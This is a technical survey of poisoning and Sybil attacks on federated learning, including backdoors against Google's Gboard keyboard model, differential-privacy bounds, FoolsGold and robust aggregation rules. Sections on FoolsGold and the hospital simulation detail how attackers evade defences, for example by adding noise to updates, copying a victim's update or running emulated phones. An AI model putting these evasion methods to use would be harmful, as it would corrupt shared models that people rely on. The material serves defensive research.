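Over the whole run, the most that one device can contribute directly falls from 8C/6,500 to 3C/6,500. The earlier system also tended to pick phones that were available more of the time, which would have favoured an attacker whose phones were always plugged in. The new system uses every upload about equally often.

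The new system should also fix a more serious weakness in the earlier design, which relied on each phone to clip its own updates and run the timer. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to "well-behaved clients", meaning devices that follow the algorithm. A phone with modified software can't weaken anyone else's privacy, but the guarantee doesn't limit what it can do to the model. The server could clip updates again when they arrive, except when it uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many updates. Google trained two of the models with secure aggregation.

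In the new system, the server's program runs the entire training loop, so a modified phone can't skip the clipping. An attacker can still upload false text but can no longer send an arbitrary update. Daly and colleagues present the change as an improvement in privacy and efficiency, but it may be just as useful against poisoning.

### How a privacy guarantee limits poisoning

Let D be the training data with one user's contribution and D′ the same data without it. Training involves random noise, so the resulting model M(D) is random too. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private at the user level if, for every set S of possible models,

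$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, which Google sets to 10⁻¹⁰ for Gboard. "User-level" means that D and D′ differ by everything one person contributed, not just one sentence.

The definition is meant to stop anyone from working out, by studying the model, what a particular person typed. It also limits attackers, because S can be any set of models, including those an attacker wants. Suppose a restaurant owner wants the keyboard to suggest the restaurant's name whenever someone types "let's eat at", and the model would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so anyway. If ε = 1, the owner can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 100,000, whatever they type.

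Now suppose the owner has k devices. Let D₀ be the data without any of them, D₁ the data with one, and so on up to D_k. Each step adds one device, so it can multiply the probability by at most e^ε. Leaving out δ, the steps combine to give

$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_{k-1}) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_0) \in S]$$

This is called group privacy: a guarantee of ε for one device becomes a guarantee of kε for k devices. With ε = 1:

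| Devices (k) | Group guarantee (kε) | Largest increase in probability (e^kε) | Limit for a 1-in-100,000 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times | 0.0027% |
| 5 | 5 | 148 times | 0.15% |
| 10 | 10 | 22,026 times | 22% |

With twelve devices, the limit passes 100%, so the guarantee no longer constrains this outcome. This limit grows exponentially with k, while the clipping bound kC/n grows only in proportion to k. The allowance δ grows too, but with ε = 1 and ten devices it would still be only about one in a million.

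Google's version of the definition compares a device's contribution with all zeros, so an invented device counts as one step and a hijacked device counts as two. The exponent for k hijacked devices is therefore 2kε. Hijacking doubles the clipping bound in the same way.

Gboard's guarantees are weaker than ε = 1. For the models that Xu and colleagues describe, ε ranges from 4.49 to 13.69. Even at 4.49, one device could in principle make an outcome 89 times as likely, and two devices about 8,000 times. Xu and colleagues point out that their guarantee is for devices, so a person with several phones has less privacy, because they get only the weaker guarantee for a group of devices. By the same reasoning, that person could also have more influence.

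### Poisoning private models in practice

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to limit how close an attacker can get to a goal. They measure the remaining distance as a cost J, which is zero if the attack succeeds perfectly. If the attacker changes k training items and the learner is ε-differentially private, then

$$J_{\text{after}} \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J_{\text{before}}$$

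To divide the cost by τ, the attacker must therefore change at least (ln τ)/ε items. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 items and cutting it by 90% takes at least 24. At ε = 1, the minimums are 1 and 3. An item here is one training record, whereas the unit in Gboard's guarantee is everything on one device. The result is weaker when δ is above zero, because changing a finite number of items might then reduce the cost to zero.

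Ma and colleagues also attacked private models. In one experiment, a model with ε = 0.1 learned from 310 orthopaedic patients to recognise abnormal spines, and the attacker wanted it to classify ten similar abnormal patients as normal. The attacker could alter between 20 and 100 records, and the attack succeeded against both privacy methods tested. In another experiment, with ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 wine records pushed the predicted quality of a very poor wine towards the top of the scale.

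Although the attackers knew all the training data, they did much less damage than the bound allows. With 100 items and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to fall to 0.005% of its original value. Ma and colleagues suggest that better attacks may exist, or that a bound based on a specific learner would be tighter than one based only on ε.

For Gboard, knowing the type of noise does give a tighter bound. Gaussian noise produces a bell curve of possible results, and an attacker can shift the curve sideways but not change its width. Google reports the strength of its guarantees as a number ρ, again with smaller values meaning stronger privacy. One device can shift the curve by at most √(2ρ) standard deviations, so k devices can shift it by at most k√(2ρ). An outcome that has probability p without the attackers then has a probability of at most

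$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + k\sqrt{2\rho}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The best English model in Google's live test of the new system had ρ = 0.215. For the 1-in-100,000 outcome, the limit is about 0.015% with one device, 16% with five and 99% with ten.

So even the tighter bound guarantees almost nothing against ten phones in a system that learns from millions. The bound has to cover every possible outcome, including small parameter shifts that an expert could detect but that would never change a suggestion, so its weakness doesn't show that ten phones could take over the keyboard. But Google can't rely on differential privacy alone to rule out poisoning by a small group, and also needs evidence about what attacks can do.

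### Experiments with clipping and backdoors

Early experiments suggested that clipping works fairly well against backdoors. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested it on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants per round. One attacker in every round tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A clipping bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little noise helped. The attack was less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of all participants.

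Sun and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might find better updates within the bound or a better strategy over many rounds. They also noted that clipping is hard to enforce under secure aggregation. Participants could prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough, but researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this.

Results on text were less encouraging. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and found that clipping plus noise cut the backdoor's success from about 88% to 16%. But on Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time after clipping. On classifying the sentiment of short texts, the backdoor succeeded about 43% of the time with clipping and 35% with added noise. The text tests are closer to what a keyboard does than the digit test is,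 though the noise was too small to give participants meaningful privacy.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a backdoor survived clipping and noise if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop it also made the model much worse at its main task.

More recent attacks adapt to the defence. In *Hammer and Anvil*, one client out of 20 defeated clipping, and attackers needed at most four clients to beat any of 13 defences. The combinations of defences that held up paired a filter for unusual updates, which catches large changes, with retraining on a small set of clean data, which removes small changes. However, one client in 20 is 5% of a round, which for Gboard would be 325 phones. The attacker in those tests also saw every honest update before sending its own. The results show that clipping is not enough against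 a strong attacker who controls 5% of a round, but they don't show that anyone could control that share of Gboard.

### The dispute over how many devices an attacker can control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that researchers usually assume far too many malicious devices. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them, as some studies assume, would control 250 million phones. The team, which included two Google researchers, considers it realistic for an attacker who only feeds in false data to control up to 0.1% of devices. They put the limit at 0.01% for attackers who send forged updates, which requires breaking into the phone's software.

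Their argument is mostly that an attack would take too much money and effort. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and modify them, or rent or build a network of hijacked ones. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep up with Google's changes to the training software. Anyone able to do all this could also use the phones for bank fraud or ransomware.

With shares this small, the researchers found even plain averaging "highly robust". But in their handwriting test, forged updates from 0.01% of devices reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, which would be a serious loss for a keyboard. False data from 0.1% of devices reduced it only to 81.4%. With simple defences such as clipping, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of devices were malicious. Limiting how much data each device could contribute was also very effective against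 false data, and may be especially useful in Google's new system, where a malicious phone can send false data but not forged updates.

However, the small shares are an assumption, not a finding. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already has good protection against Sybil attacks. They write that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the company should improve its checks on devices before it deploys federated learning.

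Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reject that assumption and argue that an attacker doesn't need to break into real phones, because one computer can run many emulators, which are programs that imitate phones. The fake phones have no real user data, but the attack doesn't need any. The attacker picks a model that performs badly, and in every round the fake phones send greatly enlarged updates that point towards it.

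In Cao and Gong's simulations with 1,000 genuine devices, ten fake ones reduced a plainly averaged model to random guessing. A hundred fakes lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points on a shopping dataset, even though the server dropped the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. In a test on clothing images, where the server also used clipping, the best accuracy it could reach under attack was 68%, compared with 85% with no attack and no clipping. Cao and Gong don't give a price for a fake device or explain how an emulator would pass a check for real phones.

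Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, suggest that the two sides are describing different systems. Gboard and Apple's Siri have protections that keep out large numbers of fakes, while apps built on third-party software may not. The researchers also tested a mixed attack, in which data from a few hijacked devices is used to train a generative model that makes realistic data for the fakes. They assumed that a hijacked device costs $1 but that only one in 100 has the target app, which makes a usable one cost $100. These are the results on an image task with 1,000 devices and a clipping bound of 0.5:

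| Attacker's devices | Assumed cost | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 5 hijacked and 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 hijacked | $10,000 | 41.7% |

The mixed attack did most of the damage of the expensive attack at a twentieth of the price. So if fakes can get in at all, the difficulty of hijacking real phones offers little protection, because the attacker needs to hijack only a handful.

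Percentages from small simulations can make attacks on large systems look easier than they are. Ten per cent of 1,000 devices is about 100 fakes, while 10% of the 11.8 million uploads used to train Google's new English model is more than a million. The next table applies the assumed shares to that model, at $25 per real phone and $1 per fake device. It leaves out the cost of modifying phones and avoiding detection.

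| Attacker's share | Devices (k) | Average number in each round | Cost with real phones | Cost with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,180 | 0.65 | $29,500 | $1,180 |
| 0.1% | 11,800 | 6.5 | $295,000 | $11,800 |
| 1% | 118,000 | 65 | $2.95 million | $118,000 |
| 10% | 1.18 million | 650 | $29.5 million | $1.18 million |

On these figures, controlling 10% of the devices with real phones is unrealistic, but a small company could afford to control 0.01%. Models for less common languages are cheaper to attack, because Google trains a separate model for each language. Xu and colleagues estimated that about 830,000 devices were available for European Portuguese, so an attacker would need only 830 phones, costing about $21,000, to control 0.1% of them. That model also had the weakest privacy guarantee of those they list (ε = 13.69), partly because each phone has to take part more often when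 the population is small.

### What device attestation changes

Device attestation largely determines whether an attacker pays for real phones or emulated ones. In attestation, a phone proves to a server that it is a genuine device running approved software, using a cryptographic key that the manufacturer or another trusted company vouches for. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention SafetyNet, Android's attestation system at the time, as one obstacle an attacker would face. If attestation works, emulators fail the check and the attacker has to buy or hijack real phones.

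Attestation can also cover the training software. Daly and colleagues cite OpenFL, an Intel system that runs training in a protected environment on each participant's machine. The server can then check which code produced an update before accepting it, so a participant can't simply forge one.

But attestation identifies devices, not people, so someone with 100 genuine phones passes the check 100 times and can type anything into the unmodified keyboard on each. Attestation therefore makes each device more expensive but doesn't limit k.

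Daly and colleagues describe how phones in Google's new system use attestation to check the servers before uploading anything. Their paper doesn't explain how the servers check that an upload comes from a genuine phone, though Google may well check this. The encryption also makes poisoned data harder to find, because Google's staff can't read the uploads and any filter has to run inside the approved program. Google can keep a filter's code secret if the filter examines each user's data separately. But a filter that compares phones to find groups uploading similar text would have to be part of the published program, where attackers could study it.

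## FoolsGold: detecting Sybils by how alike their updates are

FoolsGold is an aggregation rule for federated learning that compares participants' updates and gives little or no weight to participants whose updates are too alike. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh introduced it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) and published a revised version of the paper in 2020 as *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*. They reasoned that Sybils with a shared goal keep pushing the model in nearly the same direction, while honest participants with different data push it in different directions.

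Clipping lets a group's influence grow with k, whereas FoolsGold is designed to cut the group's combined weight to zero whatever its size. It doesn't check identities or assume a value for k, but it does need at least one honest participant with correct examples of everything the model should recognise.

### How FoolsGold sets each participant's weight

In every round, the server goes through these steps:

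1. It adds up all the updates $\Delta_{i,t}$ that participant i has sent so far, which gives a history $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}$. Single updates vary because participants train on small random batches, but much of this variation cancels out in the sum.
2. It gives more weight to the parameters that matter most for the model's predictions, which it recognises by their size in the model's final layer. Otherwise Sybils could make themselves look different by changing parameters that have no effect.
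3. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of histories:
$$c_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\|H_i\|\,\|H_j\|}$$
This is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Length makes no difference, so Sybils can't disguise themselves by scaling their updates.
4. It finds each participant's closest match, $v_i = \max_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$.
5. It pardons participants who resemble a Sybil by accident. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$, on the theory that a Sybil will resemble its fellow Sybils more closely than it resembles anyone honest.
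6. It sets $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$, then divides every α by the largest one, so that at least one participant keeps full weight.
7. It pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 with the formula
$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$
and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Then it multiplies each participant's update by α and adds the results to the model.

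The constant κ controls how sharp the last step is. With κ = 1, the value used in the experiments, any α below about 0.38 becomes 0 and any α above about 0.62 becomes 1.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are honest, and one attacker runs two Sybils. The two Sybils' updates have a similarity of 0.95. Ana's data is related to the attacker's target, so her similarity is 0.60 with one Sybil and 0.55 with the other. Ben and Cleo have a similarity of 0.20, and every other pair has 0.10.

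| Participant | Closest match | After pardoning | α | α after rescaling | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Each Sybil | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 |

Pardoning multiplies Ana's similarity to the first Sybil by 0.60/0.95. Without it, she would end up with a weight of only 0.5.

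The example also shows why the last step is necessary. If each Sybil kept its weight of 0.06, 16 of them would count as much as one honest participant, and 990 would count as much as 62 honest participants. When Fung and colleagues removed this step in a test with 990 Sybils, the attack succeeded.

### The original experiments

To show the problem, Fung and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits. Each of the ten honest participants had images of only one digit, and the attacker's accounts held images of 1s labelled as 7s.

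| Sybils | 1s read as 7s | Accuracy on the other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 88.8% |

Two accounts were enough because only one honest participant had any correctly labelled 1s. Similarly, a few fake ratings can outweigh the real ones when few people have rated a product.

With FoolsGold, the same attack failed even when 990 Sybils joined the ten honest participants. FoolsGold also stopped most attacks by five Sybils on models that recognised faces, classified network traffic or identified product reviews.

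Fung and colleagues then compared FoolsGold with three older aggregation rules, using between zero and nine Sybils. Multi-Krum discards the updates that are furthest from their nearest neighbours. The median takes the middle value of each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. FoolsGold still worked against nine Sybils, but the other three rules failed as the number of Sybils grew, even though the researchers gave Multi-Krum the exact number. Multi-Krum did especially badly because the Sybils' updates were closer together than the honest ones, so it discarded honest participants' updates.

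FoolsGold also worked when honest participants had overlapping data. The overlap ranged from none, with one digit or face per participant, to complete, with each participant holding a random sample of the whole dataset. The attack never succeeded on more than about 1% of its targets.

These experiments were small, with 10 to 50 honest participants who joined every round. Most also left out the accumulated history and the weighting of parameters, which Fung and colleagues tested separately. History mattered when the updates were noisy. In one test, Sybils that trained on one image at a time and mixed in some honest data got past FoolsGold when it didn't use history.

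A system the size of Gboard would have trouble building that history, because each phone takes part in only a few rounds. Sybils can also leave and come back under new names with an empty history. Comparing every pair among 6,500 phones would take about 21 million comparisons a round, but that is probably a smaller problem than the lack of history.

### Sybils that try to look different

An attacker who knows about FoolsGold will try to make the Sybils' updates less alike. Mixing honest data into the Sybils' training sets didn't help in Fung and colleagues' tests, because the updates still reflected a shared goal. The attack succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, whether 20% or 80% of the data was poisoned.

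Adding noise directly to the updates worked better. One Sybil adds a random vector to its update and another subtracts the same vector, so the noise cancels when the server adds the updates. This attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters but failed when it compared only the most important 10% or fewer, because the attacker had put the noise in parameters that barely affect the model, such as those for the black corners of each image. But when FoolsGold compared only 1% of the parameters, honest participants started to look alike and accuracy fell.

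In another test, the Sybils calculated how similar their updates were, sent poisoned updates only when that similarity was below a chosen threshold, and otherwise sent noise. FoolsGold caught them if the threshold was above 0.27. With a threshold of 0.01 they escaped, but they sent poison so rarely that the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for every honest participant with opposing data, compared with slightly more than one under plain averaging.

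### How much noise a Sybil needs

Noise on the parameters that FoolsGold does compare is harder to filter out. Suppose two Sybils want to send the same update u. They add independent random vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$, each s times as long as u. The dot product of their updates is

$$(u+e_1)\cdot(u+e_2) = \|u\|^2 + u\cdot e_1 + u\cdot e_2 + e_1\cdot e_2$$

Random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other and to u, so the last three terms are close to zero. The digit model has 7,840 parameters, and two random vectors of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.01 in either direction. For the same reason, the squared length of each noisy update is about $\|u\|^2 + s^2\|u\|^2$. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

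$$\text{expected similarity} \approx \frac{\|u\|^2}{\|u\|^2(1+s^2)} = \frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

The next table shows how this affects a Sybil's weight if some honest participant resembles nobody else, so that rescaling changes nothing. The last column assumes the operator also clips updates, so the noise and the attack must share the length C.

| Noise relative to the update (s) | Expected similarity | FoolsGold weight | Length left for the attack |
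|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.89 C |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.71 C |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.55 C |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.45 C |

At s = 1.5, the Sybils have full weight again and the attacker needs only about 1.8 times as many accounts as under clipping alone. The noise barely changes the direction of the Sybils' average update, because it partly cancels out across accounts. With 100 Sybils, the noise in that average is a tenth as large, relative to u, as in each update.

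The accumulated history helps detect Sybils that draw new noise every round. Over T rounds, the attack grows by a factor of T but the noise by only √T, so the similarity of two Sybils' histories rises to about $1/(1+s^2/T)$. After 100 rounds at s = 1.5, it is about 0.98. But if each Sybil chooses one noise vector at the start and adds it to every update, the similarity stays at 0.31 regardless of the number of rounds.

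This suggests that adding noise is a much easier way to evade FoolsGold than waiting for similarity to fall, though the calculation ignores any harm the noise does to the model, which might expose the attacker. Perturbed Sybils also defeated FoolsGold in a hospital simulation in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026).

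### Lone attackers and honest twins

FoolsGold reduces the weight of accounts that send similar updates, so it has no basis for reducing the weight of a malicious account acting alone. Fung and colleagues found that it performed worst against a single attacker, and they recommend combining it with a defence against small numbers of attackers. In their test, Multi-Krum removed a lone attacker while FoolsGold stopped five Sybils, and neither could do both. However, Multi-Krum requires an estimate of the number of lone attackers. Someone with ten accounts could also evade FoolsGold by giving each account a different goal, so that no two sent similar updates.

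Honest participants, however, may send very similar updates. If ten participants all have a similarity of 0.9 with one another, they all keep full weight, because the server divides every α by the largest. But if nine have a similarity of 0.9 with one another and the tenth has only 0.2 with the others, the formulas above give the tenth a weight of 1 and the other nine a weight of 0. In this extreme case, if the tenth participant is an attacker, its share of the update is 100% under FoolsGold, compared with 10% under plain averaging.

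An attacker can also get an honest participant's update rejected by copying it. *SaFL* (Ghafourian, Fierrez and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker with two accounts who copies a victim's update with one and sends a poisoned update with the other. FoolsGold rejects both the victim's update and the copy because they are alike, which leaves the poisoned update unopposed. Pardoning doesn't help, since the victim's update and the copy are equally similar to each other. The attacker has to intercept the victim's update, although someone with very similar data might be able to imitate it well enough.

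Sybils can also mount a distributed backdoor attack, in which each one teaches the model a different piece of the trigger, so their updates have less in common. Fung and colleagues listed this among the attacks that FoolsGold does not handle well. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) confirmed this weakness on a dataset of small images, where FoolsGold failed to identify the malicious updates when participants had different kinds of data.

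### The conflict with secure aggregation

FoolsGold requires access to each participant's update, which secure aggregation is designed to hide from the server. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the standard method, in which each pair of participants agrees on a random vector. One adds it to their update and the other subtracts it. The vectors cancel when the server adds up the updates, so the total is correct. But each update looks random on its own, so identical updates from two Sybils look as unrelated as any other pair.

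Fung and colleagues assume that the operator doesn't use secure aggregation, so FoolsGold would not work on the Gboard models that Google trained with secure aggregation. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) points out that the noise participants add on their own devices for differential privacy causes a similar problem, because it masks the updates that a defence would compare.

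Cryptography can partly solve this problem. In *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), participants send encrypted updates to two or more servers, which jointly compare them. The servers learn how far apart the updates are, up to an unknown scale, but can't read the updates unless all the servers collude. Kasyap and colleagues tested this with Krum, the rule on which Multi-Krum is based, which needs the same kind of pairwise comparison as FoolsGold. With two servers and a small model of 100,000 parameters, the comparison required 0.11 GB of communication for 10 participants and 26 GB for 200. If communication kept growing with the square of the number of participants, a round with 6,500 phones would require roughly 28,000 GB.

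Comparing each hidden update with one reference takes far fewer resources. In FLTrust, a rule that Kasyap and colleagues also tested, the server computes its own update from a small set of trusted data and gives more weight to participants whose updates agree more closely with it. This took about 0.5 GB for 200 participants. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) uses a similar comparison with two servers. These methods detect updates that point in the wrong direction, but they don't detect accounts that act alike. They also depend on a good reference, so a server with a few trusted English sentences would have little basis for judging an update about a local restaurant.

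### Later versions of the idea

FoolsGold is still a common benchmark. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) found FoolsGold in six of the attack papers it reviewed, more than any other defence except Krum, which was in eight.

Several successors to FoolsGold still compare updates but change what happens to participants whose updates are alike. CONTRA, which *FedLAD* (2025) describes, combines cosine similarity with a reputation score for each participant. SaFL puts similar updates into a group and uses only the group's median, so a hundred identical Sybils count as one participant instead of none. Honest participants with similar updates still count, together, as one participant, and copying a victim no longer removes the victim's contribution. But Sybils with enough noise to fall outside the group would presumably each count separately again.

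SybilWall, from *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), adapts FoolsGold to networks with no central server, where participants exchange models directly. In tests, it greatly slowed backdoor attacks but did not fully stop them.

*FedSurrogate* (2026) tries to reduce the harm to honest participants whose data is unusual. It measures how much participants' updates differ in each layer of the model and compares participants only on the layers where a backdoor seems most likely to show up. When it flags a participant as malicious, it replaces those layers of their update with the same layers from the most similar trusted participant and keeps the rest. An honest participant flagged by mistake therefore loses only part of their contribution.

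*ProDiGy* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) combines FoolsGold's penalty for very similar updates with the older assumption that honest updates are fairly close together. The server gives each participant two scores and multiplies them. The first is higher when the participant's update is close to many others, and the second is higher when the update's nearest neighbours differ from one another. Sybils that send identical updates get a low second score, while Sybils that add a lot of noise end up farther from everyone else, which lowers their first score.

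In one test, the participants had very different data, and three of the ten were attackers who sent the honest average with a small, carefully chosen shift. ProDiGy kept 66% accuracy, compared with 75% without an attack, while the best of the other rules tested, which did not include FoolsGold, reached 24%. When the attackers reversed their own updates instead, ProDiGy reached 61%, and several older rules did better, with up to 69%. Ergisi and colleagues explain that when data varies this much, a reversed update can be closer to an honest one than two honest updates are to each other.

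ProDiGy also needs an estimate of the number of malicious participants, and works best when that estimate is accurate. It assumes that fewer than half of all participants are malicious, so it offers no protection against a majority like the 990 Sybils in FoolsGold's test.

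## A simulated hospital federation: outlier rules against an identity gate

FoolsGold relies on an attacker's accounts behaving alike, while most other aggregation rules rely on attackers being a minority. Tertulino and colleagues used hospital records to train a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital, and tested what happens when an attacker breaks either assumption. They also tested an identity gate, which admits only hospitals that a trusted issuer has certified. The gate kept out every Sybil, but it couldn't stop a certified hospital from sending poisoned updates.

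### The hospitals and the attacker

The data covers 546,028 admissions of 223,452 adult patients, and 2.16% of the admissions ended in death. The researchers divided the admissions among ten simulated hospitals. Each hospital had about 8,700 to 106,000 admissions and a death rate between 0.11% and 10.5%. In each round, every hospital trained a small 4,225-parameter neural network on its own records, and a server combined the results. The attack tests ran for 50 rounds. At round 10, 2 to 15 Sybils joined, making up 17% to 60% of all participants.

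With no defence, the server takes an average that weights each participant by the number of records it claims to have. Each Sybil claimed as many as an average honest hospital, but could have claimed more because plain averaging doesn't check these numbers. If nine hospitals have 40,000 records each and a tenth hospital falsely reports 3.6 million, that hospital gets 91% of the weight with a single account.

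The study measures accuracy mainly by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Below 0.5, the model tends to give survivors higher risk scores than patients who died. Without an attack, plain averaging reached an AUC of 0.874 after 50 rounds.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

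Three of the defences limit the effect of unusual updates:

- The coordinate-wise median, which uses the middle value of each parameter, can tolerate just under half of participants being attackers. The operator doesn't need to know how many there are.
- The trimmed mean drops the same share of values from each end before averaging. That share has to be at least as large as the attackers' share, so this rule also tolerates just under half.
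- Krum picks one participant's whole update. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where f is the operator's estimate of k, and it picks the update with the smallest total. It needs n > 2f + 2, so there must be at least three more honest participants than attackers.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved error bounds for the first two. They also trained a model to read handwritten digits on 40 machines, two of which had wrong labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but was 87.2% with the median.

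*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduces Krum, which ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise collude. One would send an extreme update that drags the group's centre away from the honest participants, and the other would send an update at the new centre, which would then be closest to everyone.

*Fall of Empires* (2019) has an example with a single parameter. Three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The first row below shows this case. In the other two rows, a third attacker replaces the participant who sent −0.1.

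| Attackers | Values | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | −1.14 | −0.1 |
| 3 of 5 | −4, −3, −2, 0.1, 0.3 | −1.72 | −2 |
| 3 of 5, sending the same value | −1,000, −1,000, −1,000, 0.1, 0.3 | −599.92 | −1,000 |

With two attackers, the median is still one of the honest values, although it has the wrong sign. Three attackers can set the median to any number by all sending that number, and it ends up further from the honest values than the average does.

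A trimmed mean that drops two values from each end gives the same results as the median here. If the operator expects only one attacker and drops one value from each end, the first row gives −0.67. Krum can handle only one attacker among five participants. With f = 2, it would compare each value with only its nearest neighbour, so if two attackers sent the same number, the distance between them would be 0 and Krum would select that number.

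Both Krum and the trimmed mean therefore depend on a good estimate, f, of k. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved that the result can be arbitrarily bad if f is too low. If f is high enough, the best achievable error bound is proportional to f/(n − k − f). For ten honest hospitals and no attackers, planning for four attackers instead of one raises this factor from 0.11 to 0.67. Tertulino and colleagues gave the rules the true number of Sybils, or the highest number the rule allows, but a real operator wouldn't know the true number.

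A limit of "just under half" is too high when honest participants have different kinds of data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* that no algorithm can guarantee a good result once the attackers' share reaches 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how quickly honest participants' gradients spread apart as their average gradient grows. The limit is a half at B = 0, a third at B = 1 and a sixth at B = 2. The proof constructs two situations in which the server receives the same information but a different group is honest, so any model the server chooses will be bad in at least one of them.

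### Identical Sybils

In the first attack, every Sybil sent the same random vector. The AUC under plain averaging fell to 0.826 with two Sybils and 0.568 with five. The median still scored 0.892 with five, and the trimmed mean and Krum also did as well as they had without an attack. With ten Sybils against ten hospitals, all three failed. The median produced a model that gave every patient the same score, for an AUC of 0.500, and the other two did worse than guessing.

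Clipping held up slightly longer, scoring 0.880 against ten Sybils and 0.435 against fifteen. This version clipped every update to the median length of that round's updates rather than to a fixed bound C. A random vector with 4,225 parameters is about 65 long, much longer than an honest update. When the median length came from an honest hospital's update, clipping shrank the Sybils' vectors to that length, but with fifteen Sybils the median came from a Sybil. A fixed C would have avoided this failure, though the Sybils would still have had about 60% of the weight.

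FoolsGold scored 0.888 even with fifteen Sybils.

### Sybils that add noise or swap labels

The second attack exploited the weakness in FoolsGold that the formula 1/(1 + s²) predicts. Each Sybil added its own random noise to the shared vector, and when the noise was as strong as the vector, the similarity between Sybils fell to about 0.5. The honest hospitals' updates were more similar than that, because the hospitals were all learning to predict the same thing from similar records, so FoolsGold reduced their weight. Just five Sybils went from holding about a third of the weight at round 10 to all of it by round 26, and AUC fell to 0.464.

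The researchers left out the FoolsGold step that gives more weight to important parameters. That step probably wouldn't have helped much, because these Sybils added noise to every parameter.

The next table shows AUC with ten Sybils at different noise levels.

| Noise relative to the shared vector | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | Below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
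| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 0.792 | 0.897 | Failed |

Krum works again when the Sybils add even a little noise to their updates. Their vectors are so long that noise a tenth as strong as the vectors themselves puts them further apart than the honest updates are from each other. No noise level in the test defeated every rule, so an attacker has to know or guess which rule the server uses.

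In the third attack, each Sybil trained on 5,000 records from an honest hospital with the outcomes swapped, so that patients who died counted as survivors. This requires access to real records, but the resulting updates look much more like honest ones.

| Defence | 5 Sybils (33%) | 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
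| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
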